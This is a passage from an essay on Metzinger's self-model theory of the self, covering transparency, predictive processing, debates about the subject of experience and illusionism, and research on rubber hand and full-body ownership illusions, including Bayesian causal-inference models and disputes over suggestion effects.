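Metzinger starts from three features of ordinary experience. A person's legs, thoughts and decisions feel like that person's own. The person also feels like someone, and like the same someone from one moment to the next. Finally, experience seems to have a centre, and the person seems to be that centre. Metzinger argues that the right kind of representation could produce all three features without an inner self, though it is natural to suppose that one must own the thoughts and occupy the centre.

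That representation is the phenomenal self-model, the conscious part of the self-model. On his account, it is conscious because the brain has integrated it into a single overall model of the world. It does not run all the time. When people wake up and come to themselves, the organism is switching on the conscious self-model because it now has to direct its attention and control its body as a whole.

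What feels like one's own then depends on what the brain includes in this model. A leg or a thought can feel foreign if the brain fails to integrate it. Metzinger cites neurological patients who no longer experience a leg as theirs, and people with schizophrenia who no longer experience certain thoughts as theirs. These cases show that the feeling of ownership can vanish while the leg or thought remains. This fits the idea that a self-model supplies the feeling, but the loss could have other explanations.

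The brain also models chairs and other people, but Metzinger argues that the self-model is at the centre because it alone receives a constant supply of signals from inside the organism. The body is the one perceptual object "from which the brain can never run away". The signals come from the organs of balance, the gut and blood vessels, and the brain regions that regulate the body's chemistry. The body schema also has some background activity of its own.

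All this could happen in a system with no experience of being someone. The limping robot had a model of its own body, but there is no reason to think it had any such experience. Metzinger himself raises this objection, saying that a model of a system is only a model and that something further must turn it into a self.

### Transparency

Someone sitting in a stationary train sees the train on the next track pull out, and for a moment feels their own train move. The brain has misjudged how the body is moving, but the passenger just feels the movement and is not aware of a judgment or of a model that might be wrong. A glance at the platform ends the illusion, and even then the passenger doesn't feel one model replace another.

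*The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience* (Metzinger, 2004) gives a similar example from space flight. After some time in weightlessness, astronauts tend to lose their sense of which end of their body is the top. If a colleague touches the sole of an astronaut's foot, the sense of up and down returns at once. A tap on the head reverses it. The brain is evidently using whatever limited evidence it can get, but the astronaut simply feels the right way up or upside down.

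These are examples of transparency, in which people look through a representation to what it depicts, as they look through a clean window. According to Metzinger, this happens because introspection has access to the result of processing but not to the earlier stages that produced it. The brain does not notice that this information is missing, because failing to represent something is different from representing that it is absent.

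Metzinger offers two hypotheses about how transparency came about. The first is that the brain may activate its representations so quickly and reliably that introspection, which is slower, cannot detect them being built. The second is that evolution did not select against transparency, because an animal needed to know that a wolf was nearby and gained nothing from knowing that a representation of a wolf was active in its brain. Both are plausible, but Metzinger presents them as conjectures. The evolutionary hypothesis explains only why nothing removed transparency, so the hypothesis about speed, or something like it, is still needed to explain how transparency arises.

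Some experiences are not transparent, and Metzinger calls these opaque. A person who realises that the book in their hands is a hallucination may still see it, but now as a product of their own mind. A lucid dreamer knows that the whole scene is a dream. Ordinary thinking is opaque too, because people usually recognise their thoughts as thoughts, which may or may not be true. These cases show that transparency is a property that some conscious states have and others lack.

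The main step of the theory is to apply this to the self-model. People cannot experience their self-model as a model, so they feel in direct contact with themselves. Metzinger calls this a "naive-realistic self-misunderstanding". Naive realism is the assumption that we perceive things directly as they are, and here the thing perceived is oneself. He stresses that this sense of direct contact is only a feeling, not knowledge. In Anton's syndrome, for example, patients who are blind because of brain damage deny that they are blind. They are wrong about their own experience and cannot tell this from the experience itself. The syndrome disproves the old idea that people cannot be mistaken about their own minds. It shows that a similar mistake about the self could go unnoticed in healthy people, but not that they make one.

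Transparency also seems too general to produce a self. A transparent model of a chair or a brother makes the chair or brother seem real, but it is unclear why a transparent model of the organism should make it seem to be *me*. Metzinger says that a transparent self-model creates, by logical necessity, the experience of being infinitely close to oneself, but the necessity is hard to see. The self-model differs from the model of a brother in its place at the centre and its constant supply of bodily signals, so these must explain much of why the organism seems to be me. A critic can still ask why constant signals should make something feel like oneself rather than like a very familiar object.

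### A subject directed at an object

People usually experience themselves as looking at something, wanting something or doing something. Metzinger therefore adds another representation, which he calls the phenomenal model of the intentionality relation. In philosophy, "intentionality" means the way a mental state can be about something or directed at it. The model always represents a relation between the self and an object, for example "I am someone who is currently looking at the colour of this book", or "I am someone who is now deciding to get up and fetch some juice".

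Metzinger compares this relation to an arrow from the self to the object. The arrow can also point back at the self, as when people think about themselves, or at another person's arrow, as when someone watches a child watching a dog. An organism with only a model of the world and a model of the self would experience itself as one item in the world. Once it also represents itself as directed at things, it has a point of view on them.

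The arrow leaves out nearly everything that happens between the object and the person. Light reflects off the book, the eye converts it into nerve signals, and several areas of the brain analyse the signals, but the person just sees the book. Action seems equally direct, even though the brain has to predict the arm's movement and correct it on the way when a person reaches for a cup. Metzinger compares the result to a user-friendly computer interface. The self that appears in it "does not have a brain, a motor system, or sensory organs". It sees "with his eyes" and acts "with his hands", and knows nothing of the visual or motor cortex.

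The self-model depicts a subject who uses eyes and hands, but it leaves out the machinery that connects the subject to them. Such a subject resembles a driver, separate from the body it owns or runs. This part of the theory comes closest to explaining why people feel separate from their bodies.

The arrow may also encourage the idea that the mind deals with non-physical things. The object it points to often has no counterpart in the world, as when someone plans a holiday or imagines a unicorn. Metzinger argues that because people recognise such objects as products of thought, philosophers such as Franz Brentano inevitably took them to be of a special, non-physical kind. His argument is meant to explain a philosophical doctrine, and he does not test whether people without philosophical training draw the same conclusion. It also concerns only the objects of thought, so a further step would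 be needed to conclude that the thinker is non-physical.

### Slow levels and fast levels

Metzinger's theory fits well with predictive processing. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) places the phenomenal self-model in a hierarchy of predictions. The lowest levels predict the signals of a single sense. Higher levels combine the senses and predict more general things, such as the body's location. The self is at the top, modeled as the single cause of all these signals. If the sight of a hand, the pressure on its palm and the effort of moving it all change together, one body that belongs to one self is a good explanation.

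In Limanowski and Blankenburg's diagram, transparency increases from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top, where the self is completely transparent. They connect this with a proposal by the philosopher Jakob Hohwy and others about why people cannot change a perception by reasoning. The higher levels predict more abstractly and over longer periods than the lower ones. In the train, the thought "we have not left yet" covers several minutes and does not specify the exact flow of light across the eye. The lower levels revise their estimates of movement many times within that period, so the thought is too slow and too coarse to correct them.

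This account explains well why illusions persist in people who know better, but it explains transparency less well. A slow and abstract level could, in principle, still represent the results from lower levels as estimates, even if it could not check them. To explain why people do not experience their perceptions as estimates, the account still needs Metzinger's claim that the earlier stages are unavailable to introspection.

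Limanowski and Blankenburg also give a reason why transparency might be useful. A self-model that represented itself as a model would have to represent its own modelling, then its modelling of that modelling, and so on without end. Transparency stops this regress and saves the brain a great deal of computation. But the brain could also stop the regress later, by representing its self-model as a simplification without representing every detail of how it works, just as a map can carry the words "this map is not to scale" without containing a smaller map of itself. No self-model can be complete, then, but it doesn't follow that people must mistake it for a self.

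A representation's height in the hierarchy also cannot fully determine whether people can recognise it as a representation. Thoughts are among the most abstract things the brain produces, yet Metzinger describes them as opaque, meaning that people can recognise them as representations. The diagram does not contradict him, because it covers only the basic experience of being a self.

On the predictive account, the brain keeps a model if it explains the incoming signals better than its rivals do, even if the model is false. When a passenger wrongly feels that their train is moving, the illusion ends once they look at the platform and see that it isn't. It is hard to say what evidence could reveal that a self-model was wrong about what the self is made of. No sense organ detects the activity of neurons, so this mistake would produce no prediction error to correct it.

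### Why the content should be a separate self

Transparency makes people believe whatever a model depicts. If the brain depicted its owner as a hundred and fifty pounds of living tissue with a brain in charge, transparency would make that seem just as obvious. Transparency therefore cannot explain why people think of themselves as separate from the body. The explanation has to come from what the self-model includes and leaves out.

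The self-model's omission of the brain is the theory's best candidate for what misleads people into thinking they are separate from their bodies. But as Metzinger himself points out, failing to represent something is different from representing its absence, so a model that leaves out the brain does not depict a self without one. Someone who relied on a street map that omits the sewers could easily come to believe that the town had none, but they would have to infer it. Ibn Sina made the same inference about the floating man. The self-model might supply the premise that no brain appears in self-awareness, and something else, perhaps the clash between intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, might lead people to conclude that they are separate from their bodies.

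Another difficulty is that the model includes so much of the body. Metzinger anchors the self in balance, the gut and the blood vessels, so one would expect the self to feel thoroughly embodied. People do feel this way most of the time, as Descartes observed. The theory can accommodate both this feeling and the feeling of being separate from the body if the model depicts the body as something the self has but leaves out how the brain produces the self. That would explain why people feel that they own and run their bodies. It would not explain why they would feel located somewhere else, and it does not by itself suggest that they could survive without a body. To explain the idea of the soul, Metzinger relies on out-of-body experiences instead.

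### Whose illusion is it?

One objection to calling the self an illusion is that someone must be under that illusion, and that someone would seem to be a self. Descartes similarly concluded that he must exist even if he was deceived about everything else. Metzinger raises the objection against his own view. In 2004 he accepted it as a paradox and called the conscious self "an illusion which is no one's illusion". In 2008 he wrote instead that the conscious self is neither a form of knowledge nor an illusion, because only something with concepts and beliefs can be right or wrong, and the basic processes that build the self-model lack both.

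That goes too far in one respect, because a representation can be wrong even if nobody believes it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank even when nobody is in the car. Metzinger himself applies the idea to a woman born without forearms and legs who had felt phantom limbs for as long as she could remember. He calls this a form of misrepresentation because the limbs had never existed. A self-model can likewise be false without anyone believing it, as long as a system uses the model and the model gets some fact wrong.

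A self-model can be inaccurate without misleading anyone, but people do sincerely say that they are something apart from their bodies. The simplest answer to who is misled is the human being. Human beings have concepts and beliefs, and they can draw the wrong conclusion from how things seem. If a woman believes that she is an immaterial soul, but she is in fact a living organism, then the organism has a false belief about itself. Metzinger comes close to this answer when he says that people are systems that constantly confuse themselves with the content of their self-model. He then calls this a metaphor that contains a logical mistake, because there is nobody inside who could be confused. But the confusion doesn't require an inner person, because an adult human being can confuse one thing with another.

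The self-model hypothesis attributes a mind's mistaken belief that it is separate from its body to simplification, not to a motive. Unlike Mazor's account of strategic self-deception, it therefore does not require a deceiver.

If the organism is what thinks, believes and makes mistakes, it is natural to say, as Newen does, that the organism is the self. That makes it harder for Metzinger to deny that selves exist. He could still deny the kind of self he usually has in view, one that could go on existing without the body and brain. In *Being No One* (2003) he put the conclusion more dramatically: "No one ever was or had a self." The philosopher Graham Harman objects in *The Problem With Metzinger* that brain science does not establish this. Harman agrees that hidden processes produce the conscious mind, but argues that things made of smaller processes can be real in their own right. On this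 view, Metzinger's denial comes from assumptions about what exists that he brought to the science.

Metzinger's later remarks make the strong conclusion harder to defend. In *Splendor and misery of self-models* (2018), an interview with Jakub Limanowski and Raphaël Millière, he said that he regards "representation" as a tool that science may one day throw away. If talk of models is only a useful way to describe the brain at present, it can help predict experience, but it is a weak basis for deciding what exists.

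Metzinger's theory also suggests why the objection seems so powerful. The brain represents experience as happening to a subject who is directed at whatever is in view. When people imagine the self-model, they therefore picture a subject looking at it, but that onlooker is part of what the brain depicts. In Shakespeare's play, Othello is deceived about his wife, but the actor playing him knows the whole plot, so the deception exists within the story and nobody on the stage has a false belief. In the same way, the self-model may depict a subject to whom things appear without requiring another subject to watch the depiction. The comparison helps to explain why people look for an inner victim of the illusion. It does not identify anyone who has made a mistake, so it works best together with the simpler answer that the human being is the one who is mistaken.

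Daniel Dennett offered a different way to do without an inner self. Engineers can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict when the chair will tip over, but nobody will find it by taking the chair apart, because it is an abstraction. Dennett proposed that the self is a centre of narrative gravity, the point around which the stories that people tell about themselves, and that others tell about them, are organised. On this view, looking for the self in the brain would be as misguided as looking for the centre of gravity among the chair's parts.

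Dennett and Metzinger both deny that the self is a part of the person, but Dennett's centre of narrative gravity is different from Metzinger's self-model. A centre of narrative gravity depends on stories, whereas the self-model, in its basic form, needs no language and could exist in animals. The self-model also has a physical carrier, a pattern of brain activity that helps to control the body, while a centre of gravity exerts no force. People can talk about a chair's centre of gravity without being under an illusion, as long as they don't take it for an object hidden in the chair. Likewise, they can say "I" without error, provided they do not conclude that the word names a small thing inside them.

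### Can there be experience without a subject?

The claim that the organism holds the false belief identifies who is mistaken, but not who or what has the experience. Some philosophers think this second question is deeper and that no theory of self-models can answer it.

The psychologist William James distinguished two senses of the self, the "Me" and the "I". The "Me" is what people experience as themselves, such as their face in a mirror or their voice on a recording. The "I" is whatever has the experience. Woźniak (2018) argues in *"I" and "Me"* that theories of the self-model explain the "Me", and that the nature of the "I" is a problem for metaphysics.

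Woźniak argues that no item of experience can be the subject, since any item could become an object. This includes a person's own thoughts, which might seem to belong to the "I" because when I think about my sister, she is the object of the thought and I am its subject. Woźniak points to people who experience some of their thoughts as another's. To find a thought foreign, a person has to treat it as an object, so the thought cannot be what has the experience. The person might insist, "It is still I who find these thoughts foreign," but that is another thought, which could also come to seem foreign in a more elaborate delusion. This step can be repeated without end.

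The remaining possibilities are that the subject does not appear in experience at all, or that it appears in some way other than as an item. The philosopher Dan Zahavi holds the second view and has defended it with Uriah Kriegel. My toothache is present to me in a way that it is not present to my dentist, however much the dentist knows about it. Zahavi and Kriegel call this the "for-me-ness" of experience. It is part of how the pain is felt, not an extra sensation alongside it. Zahavi's minimal self is no more than this for-me-ness. He does not infer it as a hidden cause or describe it as an inner object, so neither Hume's failure to find a self among his perceptions nor the discovery that the brain contains no such object is evidence against it.

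Woźniak asks whether I could ever have an experience with my sister's for-me-ness instead of my own. If so, for-me-ness looks like one more item that can come and go, and then it belongs to the "Me". If not, it is hard to distinguish from the bare fact that every experience is somebody's. Zahavi and Kriegel distinguish the two by accepting that fact and adding that people also feel it. But if for-me-ness is present in every experience and never varies, nobody can compare an experience that has it with one that lacks it, so it is hard to show that people feel it.

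Some people report experiences without a subject. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, quotes Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who suffered a head injury in a car accident and later described an awareness with "no I as its subject and no content as its object". People have described similar experiences during meditation and on strong psychedelic drugs. If these descriptions are accurate, experience does not require a subject, as Metzinger's theory implies.

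Coseru thinks they are not accurate. A person may lose all sense of place, time, control and personal history, but a conscious state must still involve some awareness of itself. Otherwise nothing would distinguish it from an unconscious state, and the person would have nothing to report. Coseru borrows the Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan's comparison to spectators at a parade, who do not have to join it to be present to themselves. The subject can likewise be present without being one of the things it attends to, and can remain when there is nothing left to attend to.

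Metzinger replies, in a passage Coseru quotes, that people may simply be unable to imagine consciousness without a subject. Following Dennett, he warns against mistaking "a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". This reply is fair but limited. Coseru's argument from reports also proves less than it seems to, because it depends on how memory works. Limanowski and Millière suggested to Metzinger that the brain might store an experience that had no subject and add the subject only on recall, retrieving the experience as a memory of something that happened to "me".

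But the reports do not establish Metzinger's view either, and he is suspicious of them. He asks why the person has an autobiographical memory of the episode if nobody was there, and how the person knows how long it lasted if it was timeless. He suspects that people remember incomplete versions of such states, in which part of the self-model was still recording.

In the interview, Metzinger extended this doubt to the ordinary sense of self, including the "minimal" selfhood that he and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke had tried to define in 2009. Looking inward for the most basic sense of self takes an effort of attention, which creates the feeling of being someone who is making that effort. People who look this way therefore never find the bare sense of self, if there is one, just as nobody can open a refrigerator door to check whether the light goes out when it closes. Metzinger concludes that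 reports about the core of the self will reflect what people already believe. He doubts that a meditator would describe an experience as "emptiness" without twenty-five centuries of Buddhist philosophy centered on that idea.

This is awkward for Zahavi, whose view relies on what people can notice about their own experience, and just as awkward for Metzinger, whose main prediction is that the feeling of being a self would disappear if the self-model became fully opaque. He thinks that psychedelic drugs can bring people close to this state by making them directly aware that their experience is a model. Limanowski and Blankenburg suggest that depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel unreal or detached from themselves, may also involve a loss of transparency. But researchers would have to rely on subjects' own reports that the self had gone, and Metzinger distrusts such reports. Brain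 measurements could help only once researchers knew which kinds of brain activity make a representation transparent.

If Zahavi and Coseru are right, the first claim of the self-model hypothesis must be narrowed. Most of the experienced self could still be the content of a model, but the fact that experience is *for* someone would not be. This would make little difference to the question of separation, because a minimal self has no location of its own and does not drive a body, and nothing about it implies that it is non-physical or survives death. The features that make the self seem separate all belong to what James called the "Me", and the self-model may still be wrong about them.

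### Illusions about the self and illusions about experience

Philosophers use "illusionism" for two views that are easy to confuse. One is that there is no self of the kind people seem to be. The other is that experience lacks the qualities it seems to have. Metzinger is close to the first view, though he has doubts about the word "illusion". He does not hold the second, and says explicitly that the experience of being a self exists.

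Keith Frankish defends the second view. When people see red or feel pain, they seem to be aware of a special quality, the redness of the red or the hurtfulness of the pain, which a description of the brain would leave out. According to Coseru's summary, Frankish denies that experiences have such qualities. He argues that they seem to because people's awareness of their own mental states is distorted, and they misrepresent those states as having qualities they lack. Graziano, who also traces beliefs about consciousness to an inaccurate model, prefers to call its content a "caricature".

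The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Galen Strawson, whom Coseru follows. He argues that if it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain, because the seeming already hurts. An amputee can feel pain in a hand that no longer exists and so be wrong about where the pain is, but the pain is still real. An illusion of experience would therefore be an experience. Illusionists reply that "seeming" can mean only that the brain represents one of its states as having a quality that nothing actually has, as a painting can show a fire without being hot. Strawson's supporters answer that this leaves out what needs explaining. The two sides disagree about whether there is more to feeling pain than representing oneself as being in pain, and neither has found an argument that the other accepts.

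The objection does not work against illusionism about the self. A person can seem to herself to be an immaterial soul without being one, just as a passenger can feel her train move while it is standing still. At most, the seeming requires a subject in Zahavi's minimal sense. So someone can accept that pain is exactly as it feels and still think that people are badly wrong about what they are.

The difference between the two views matters for one sense of "separate", the belief that the mind is not made of physical stuff. If Frankish is right, people who think pain must be more than brain activity have misunderstood the pain itself, and the self-model is a natural place to look for the cause. If experience has qualities that no physical description can capture, this belief may be partly true, however people came to hold it. The belief that one is a small driver behind the eyes would be false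 in either case.

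## How the brain infers which body is its own and where it is

A brain that models its own body has to keep the model up to date, because limbs move and bodies change. It has to work out from the senses which nearby things belong to the body and where they are. Psychologists can study how brains do this by giving people misleading sensory evidence.

Botvinick and Cohen (1998) introduced the best-known method in *Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see*. Ten people each sat with their left arm hidden behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber hand on the table in front of them. An experimenter used two paintbrushes to stroke the hidden hand and the rubber hand in time with each other. After ten minutes, people tended to report that they felt the touch where they saw the brush and that the rubber hand felt like their own. They also judged their real hand to be closer to the rubber one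 than it was. Researchers call this shift proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

Everyone in the experiment knew the hand was rubber, but it still felt like their own. That knowledge evidently had little effect on the process that produced the feeling.

### One hand or two

The brain has two signals about the position of the hand, one from proprioception and one from the eyes. If both come from the same hand, the brain can combine them by the precision weighting described earlier, which for two senses gives:

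combined position = (felt position / σ²felt + seen position / σ²seen) / (1 / σ²felt + 1 / σ²seen)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each signal, so 1/σ² is its precision. The formula assumes the brain has no earlier expectation about where the hand will be.

In an example with invented numbers, the hidden hand feels as if it is at 0 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the rubber hand appears at 15 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The precisions are 1/9 and 1, so vision gets nine tenths of the weight and the combined position is 13.5 cm. If people's brains always combined seen and felt positions this way, anyone who looked at another person's hand would feel their own hand jump towards it.

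Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, therefore propose that the brain also estimates how likely it is that the two signals have one source. This is called Bayesian causal inference. The brain starts with a prior probability, p, that what it sees and what it feels come from the same thing. It then compares how probable the signals would be if there were one source (L₁) with how probable they would be if there were two (L₂):

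probability of one source = p × L₁ / (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂)

Signals that agree in place and time increase L₁. Seeing and feeling a stroke at the same moment is therefore evidence for one hand, while seeing and feeling it at different moments is evidence for two.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 0.5 and that the signals are four times as probable with two sources as with one. The probability of one source is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The brain has two candidate positions for the real hand, 13.5 cm if there is one source and 0 cm if there are two. Samad and colleagues assume that it minimises its average squared error, which it can do by weighting each candidate by its probability. The resulting estimate is 0.2 × 13.5 + 0.8 × 0, or 2.7 cm. If p were 0.8, the same signals would make one source as likely as two, and the estimate would be 6.75 cm.

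Limanowski and Blankenburg instead describe the process as a competition that the single best explanation wins. In the example, the hand would then still be felt at 0 cm, because two sources are more likely than one. But in experiments, people usually feel their hand to be only part of the way towards the rubber one, which averaging explains more directly.

### Testing the model

The causal-inference model implies that stroking helps but isn't necessary, and that a rubber hand lying close to the real one in a natural position may be enough. This went against the accepted view, so Samad and colleagues tested it by asking people about the rubber hand before anyone had touched it. Of those who saw one, 73% already agreed that it felt like their hand. The researchers then compared the drift in four groups of 21 people. It was largest after synchronous stroking, smaller but still reliable after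 asynchronous stroking or no stroking, and not reliable in people who saw no rubber hand. The model also predicts that the illusion fades as the gap between the hands approaches 30 cm, and an earlier experiment had found a limit of 27.5 cm.

The drift after asynchronous stroking fits the model less well, since mistimed strokes should make a single source seem less likely. Samad and colleagues suggest that people still linked the strokes because each one on the rubber hand regularly accompanied one on the real hand.

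Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, fitted the model to individual people. They tapped a rubber hand and the participant's real hand up to half a second apart, then asked whether the rubber hand felt like the participant's own. Participants said yes in 94% of trials when the taps coincided and in about 20% when they were 500 milliseconds apart. Participants felt the illusion more often when augmented-reality glasses made their view of the rubber hand noisier. The model predicts this, because a brain that is less sure when a tap happened has weaker evidence that the two taps happened at different times. A model that ignored this uncertainty fitted the answers less well. The best-fitting prior averaged 0.80, so participants seem to have started out assuming strongly that the hand they saw was the hand they felt.

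A good fit does not prove that the brain performs this calculation. Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, gave a humanoid robot a network of simulated neurons that learned by watching the robot's own arm move. They then showed the robot an image of its hand turned away from the true direction. When the image was 12 degrees off, the robot misjudged its hand's direction by 12 degrees. At 30 degrees the error was 24, and at 45 degrees it was zero, because the robot had stopped relying on the image. The network relied on vision only while the conflict was small, even though nobody had programmed the formulas above into it. There is also no reason to think the robot felt that the hand was its own, so drift alone is poor evidence of a feeling of ownership.

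### From a hand to a whole body

In 2007 two groups extended the method to the whole body. In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager and colleagues had people stand wearing a headset that showed them their own back, filmed from two metres behind. An experimenter stroked each person's back, so they felt the strokes and saw them land on the figure in front. When the felt and seen strokes were in time, people tended to feel that the figure was their own body. The researchers then blindfolded them, moved them away and asked them to walk back to where they had stood. People stopped too far forward, towards where they had seen the figure.

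In *The experimental induction of out-of-body experiences*, Ehrsson also used cameras to show people their own backs, but touched each person's chest with a rod, out of the cameras' view, while moving a second rod towards the space just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would have been. People reported that they were sitting behind their own body and looking at it. When Ehrsson swung a hammer at the empty space below the cameras, their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose as if they were in danger.

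The view was almost the same in both experiments, but people's sense of where they were shifted forwards to the figure in one and backwards to the cameras in the other. The difference depended largely on where people saw the touch they felt. Causal inference gives a natural explanation, because the brain can account for what it sees and feels with one body if it puts that body in the wrong place.

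In a third version, described in *Bodily illusion enhances subjective fear of safety-margin violations surrounding the bodily self* (2025), people look down through a headset and see a mannequin where their own body should be. If they feel touches on their own body in time with touches on the mannequin, the mannequin comes to feel like their body.

These results may be weaker evidence about the whole self than they seem. Limanowski (2014), in *What can body ownership illusions tell us about minimal phenomenal selfhood?*, points out that the illusion might affect only the part that the experimenter strokes, such as the torso. The illusion might also change only particular features of the self, such as how it looks or where it is (part of what William James called the "Me"), and leave the basic experience of being someone (the "I") unchanged.

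### Are people only experiencing what they expect?

Someone who sees two brushes moving together can guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. People may respond by saying what they think the experimenter wants, or the cues may change what they feel, as hypnotic suggestions can. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, call the ability to change one's own experience in this way phenomenological control. To people who use it, the change feels involuntary.

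In one study, 353 students took the rubber hand test and a test of how readily they respond to hypnotic suggestion. Among the 124 who had received no special instructions about what to expect, the average rating for the illusion, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.9 after synchronous stroking and −0.7 after asynchronous stroking. The felt position of their own hand drifted toward the rubber hand by an average of 0.93 cm after synchronous stroking and 0.38 cm after asynchronous stroking. Across the whole sample, more hypnotisable students gave higher ratings. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings after synchronous stroking and 2% of the variation in drift.

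To test whether expectation causes the illusion, Lush and colleagues told one group to expect it from asynchronous strokes instead. The students evidently did not believe this, because their expectations did not change as planned. The study therefore shows that hypnotisability and the illusion are related, but not that suggestion produces the illusion.

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (2022). They argued that the illusion should be measured by the difference between responses to synchronous and asynchronous stroking, and found that hypnotisability did not predict this difference. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of the students reported the illusion. In an earlier study of 40 people, *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights* (2020), Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari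 found that highly hypnotisable people reported more ownership overall, but synchrony made about as much difference to them as to everyone else.

That settles the matter only if people expect the same from both kinds of stroking. In their reply to Ehrsson and colleagues, Lush and Seth (2022) argue that people expect more from synchronous strokes, however hypnotisable they are. People with a talent for phenomenological control could meet that expectation by having the experience, and others by adjusting their answers. Expectations could also confound physical measures. In *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* (2021), Lush, Seth and Dienes report two studies, of 140 and 45 people, in which participants also expected synchronous strokes to produce more drift and a larger skin response. A similar objection applies to brain scans. In NeuroBanter's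 *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020), Seth and others note that a person who changes an experience to suit the situation presumably changes the brain activity behind it too.

Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, reanalysed the data from the same 353 students, this time including each student's own expectations. The type of stroking mattered two to three times as much as hypnotisability or expectation, and expectation hardly mattered. This is good evidence against the claim that suggestion explains the whole illusion, though a single rating given beforehand may miss much of what people expect once the stroking starts.

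The timing data also favour the sensory explanation. Ehrsson and colleagues point out that the illusion weakens gradually as the delay grows and, in several experiments, disappears at 200 to 300 milliseconds, which matches the limits within which the brain combines sight and touch. People are unlikely to have such exact expectations. But if a delay were too short to notice, they would also have no cue to expect a change, so timing does not completely separate the two explanations.

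According to *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* (2025), mice turned their eyes towards a threatened artificial limb more strongly, and for longer, if the experimenters had first stroked it in time with the real one. Suggestion can hardly explain this, because a mouse is unlikely to guess the hypothesis. But synchronous stroking may have taught the mice to attend to the artificial limb, so the result is better evidence that the brain links the two limbs than that the mice felt the artificial one was theirs.

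A more direct test would use suggestion to reverse the illusion. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control*, a study plan with no results yet, proposes suggesting to people in the top tenth for phenomenological control that asynchronous strokes will work better than synchronous ones. The plan acknowledges that support for its theory has so far been correlational. *Trust me, you are there* (Frisco, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) also studies how verbal manipulation affects people in a virtual version of the illusion. It describes the relation between owning a body and feeling located in it as still debated.

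On present evidence, sight and touch probably account for most of the rubber hand illusion, and suggestion adds to what people report. For the self-model hypothesis, it matters more whether suggestion changes what people feel or only what they say. If it makes a rubber hand feel like one's own, then the felt body still depends on what the brain represents, whatever led the brain to represent it. If people are only being obliging, the illusion shows nothing about how they experience their bodies. Lush and Seth think that both happen. Their analysis predicted that only students in the top 31% for hypnotisability would even mildly agree that the rubber hand felt like theirs, so the feeling of ownership, the most striking part of the illusion, is also the most open to doubt.

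### A model for staying alive

The brain senses the outside of the body through sight and touch, and the heart, lungs and gut through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, argue that the brain also uses prediction to process interoceptive signals, and that its predictions help keep the body alive.

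When someone stands up quickly, blood drains towards the legs and the pressure in the arteries of the neck falls. On this account, the brain is predicting a normal pressure, so the fall produces a prediction error. The brain could reduce the error by lowering its prediction, but a person whose brain did this too readily would faint. Instead, reflexes speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels until the signal matches the prediction, which works like the setting on a thermostat. The reflexes act on the prediction only if the brain gives it enough weight, or precision, relative to the incoming signal.

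Seth and Friston think these predictions also shape emotion and the sense of being an embodied self. On this view, an organism needs a self-model mainly because it has to regulate a living body.

The experimental evidence linking interoception to body ownership is weaker than the evidence for sight and touch. Limanowski cites experiments in which the real hand cooled during the rubber hand illusion and reacted more strongly to histamine, as if the body had begun to regulate it less. An earlier study found that people who were good at counting their heartbeats felt the illusion less, but Slater and Ehrsson note that more recent work casts doubt on the connection. The case for interoceptive inference therefore rests largely on the general argument that a brain has to control the body's internal state.

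If the argument is right, it worsens an existing problem for Metzinger's theory, because a model that exists to regulate breathing, hunger and blood pressure should represent its owner as a breathing, hungry animal.

A model's purpose does not determine what it depicts, so a model that helps regulate the body may depict mostly what the animal needs and what threatens it, and very little of the organs being regulated. For example, people with low blood sugar feel hungry and notice the smell from a bakery, but they do not feel their blood sugar. Someone frightened by a dog attends to the dog, even as their brain raises their heart rate.

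### The body that drops out of view

Limanowski draws on philosophers such as Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that people experience their bodies in two ways. The body can be an object, as when someone examines a hand for a splinter. It is also what people see, reach and walk with, and they hardly notice it while using it. Someone typing thinks about the sentence, not their fingers. Limanowski suggests that this "experiential absence" of the body may give people the feeling of simply being there in the world.

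Predictive processing may explain why the body usually goes unnoticed. When the body works as the brain predicts, the brain has few prediction errors to correct. A stone in the shoe produces an error that persists as we walk, so we notice the foot at once.

This would explain how the self can seem to be something other than the body even though the self-model is thoroughly bodily. The brain keeps modelling the body, but in a healthy person most of that model stays in the background, while the person stays aware of the object of attention and of themselves attending to it. It also helps explain why people sometimes feel united with their bodies and sometimes feel separate from them.

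However, this explanation has the same gap as the one based on the brain's absence from the self-model. It does not explain why people who do not notice their bodies would infer that they are separate from them.

Illness also complicates the explanation that people seem separate from their bodies because they don't notice them. If that were the reason, pain should make people feel more bodily, as Descartes thought it did. But people in pain also say things like "my back is killing me", as if the back were an opponent. A failing body becomes an object of attention, and it is easy to think of an object as something other than oneself. So both an unnoticed body and a failing one could encourage the idea of a separate owner. That makes the idea's persistence less surprising, but it also makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any effect of illness would fit it.

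### Is the whole organism the model?

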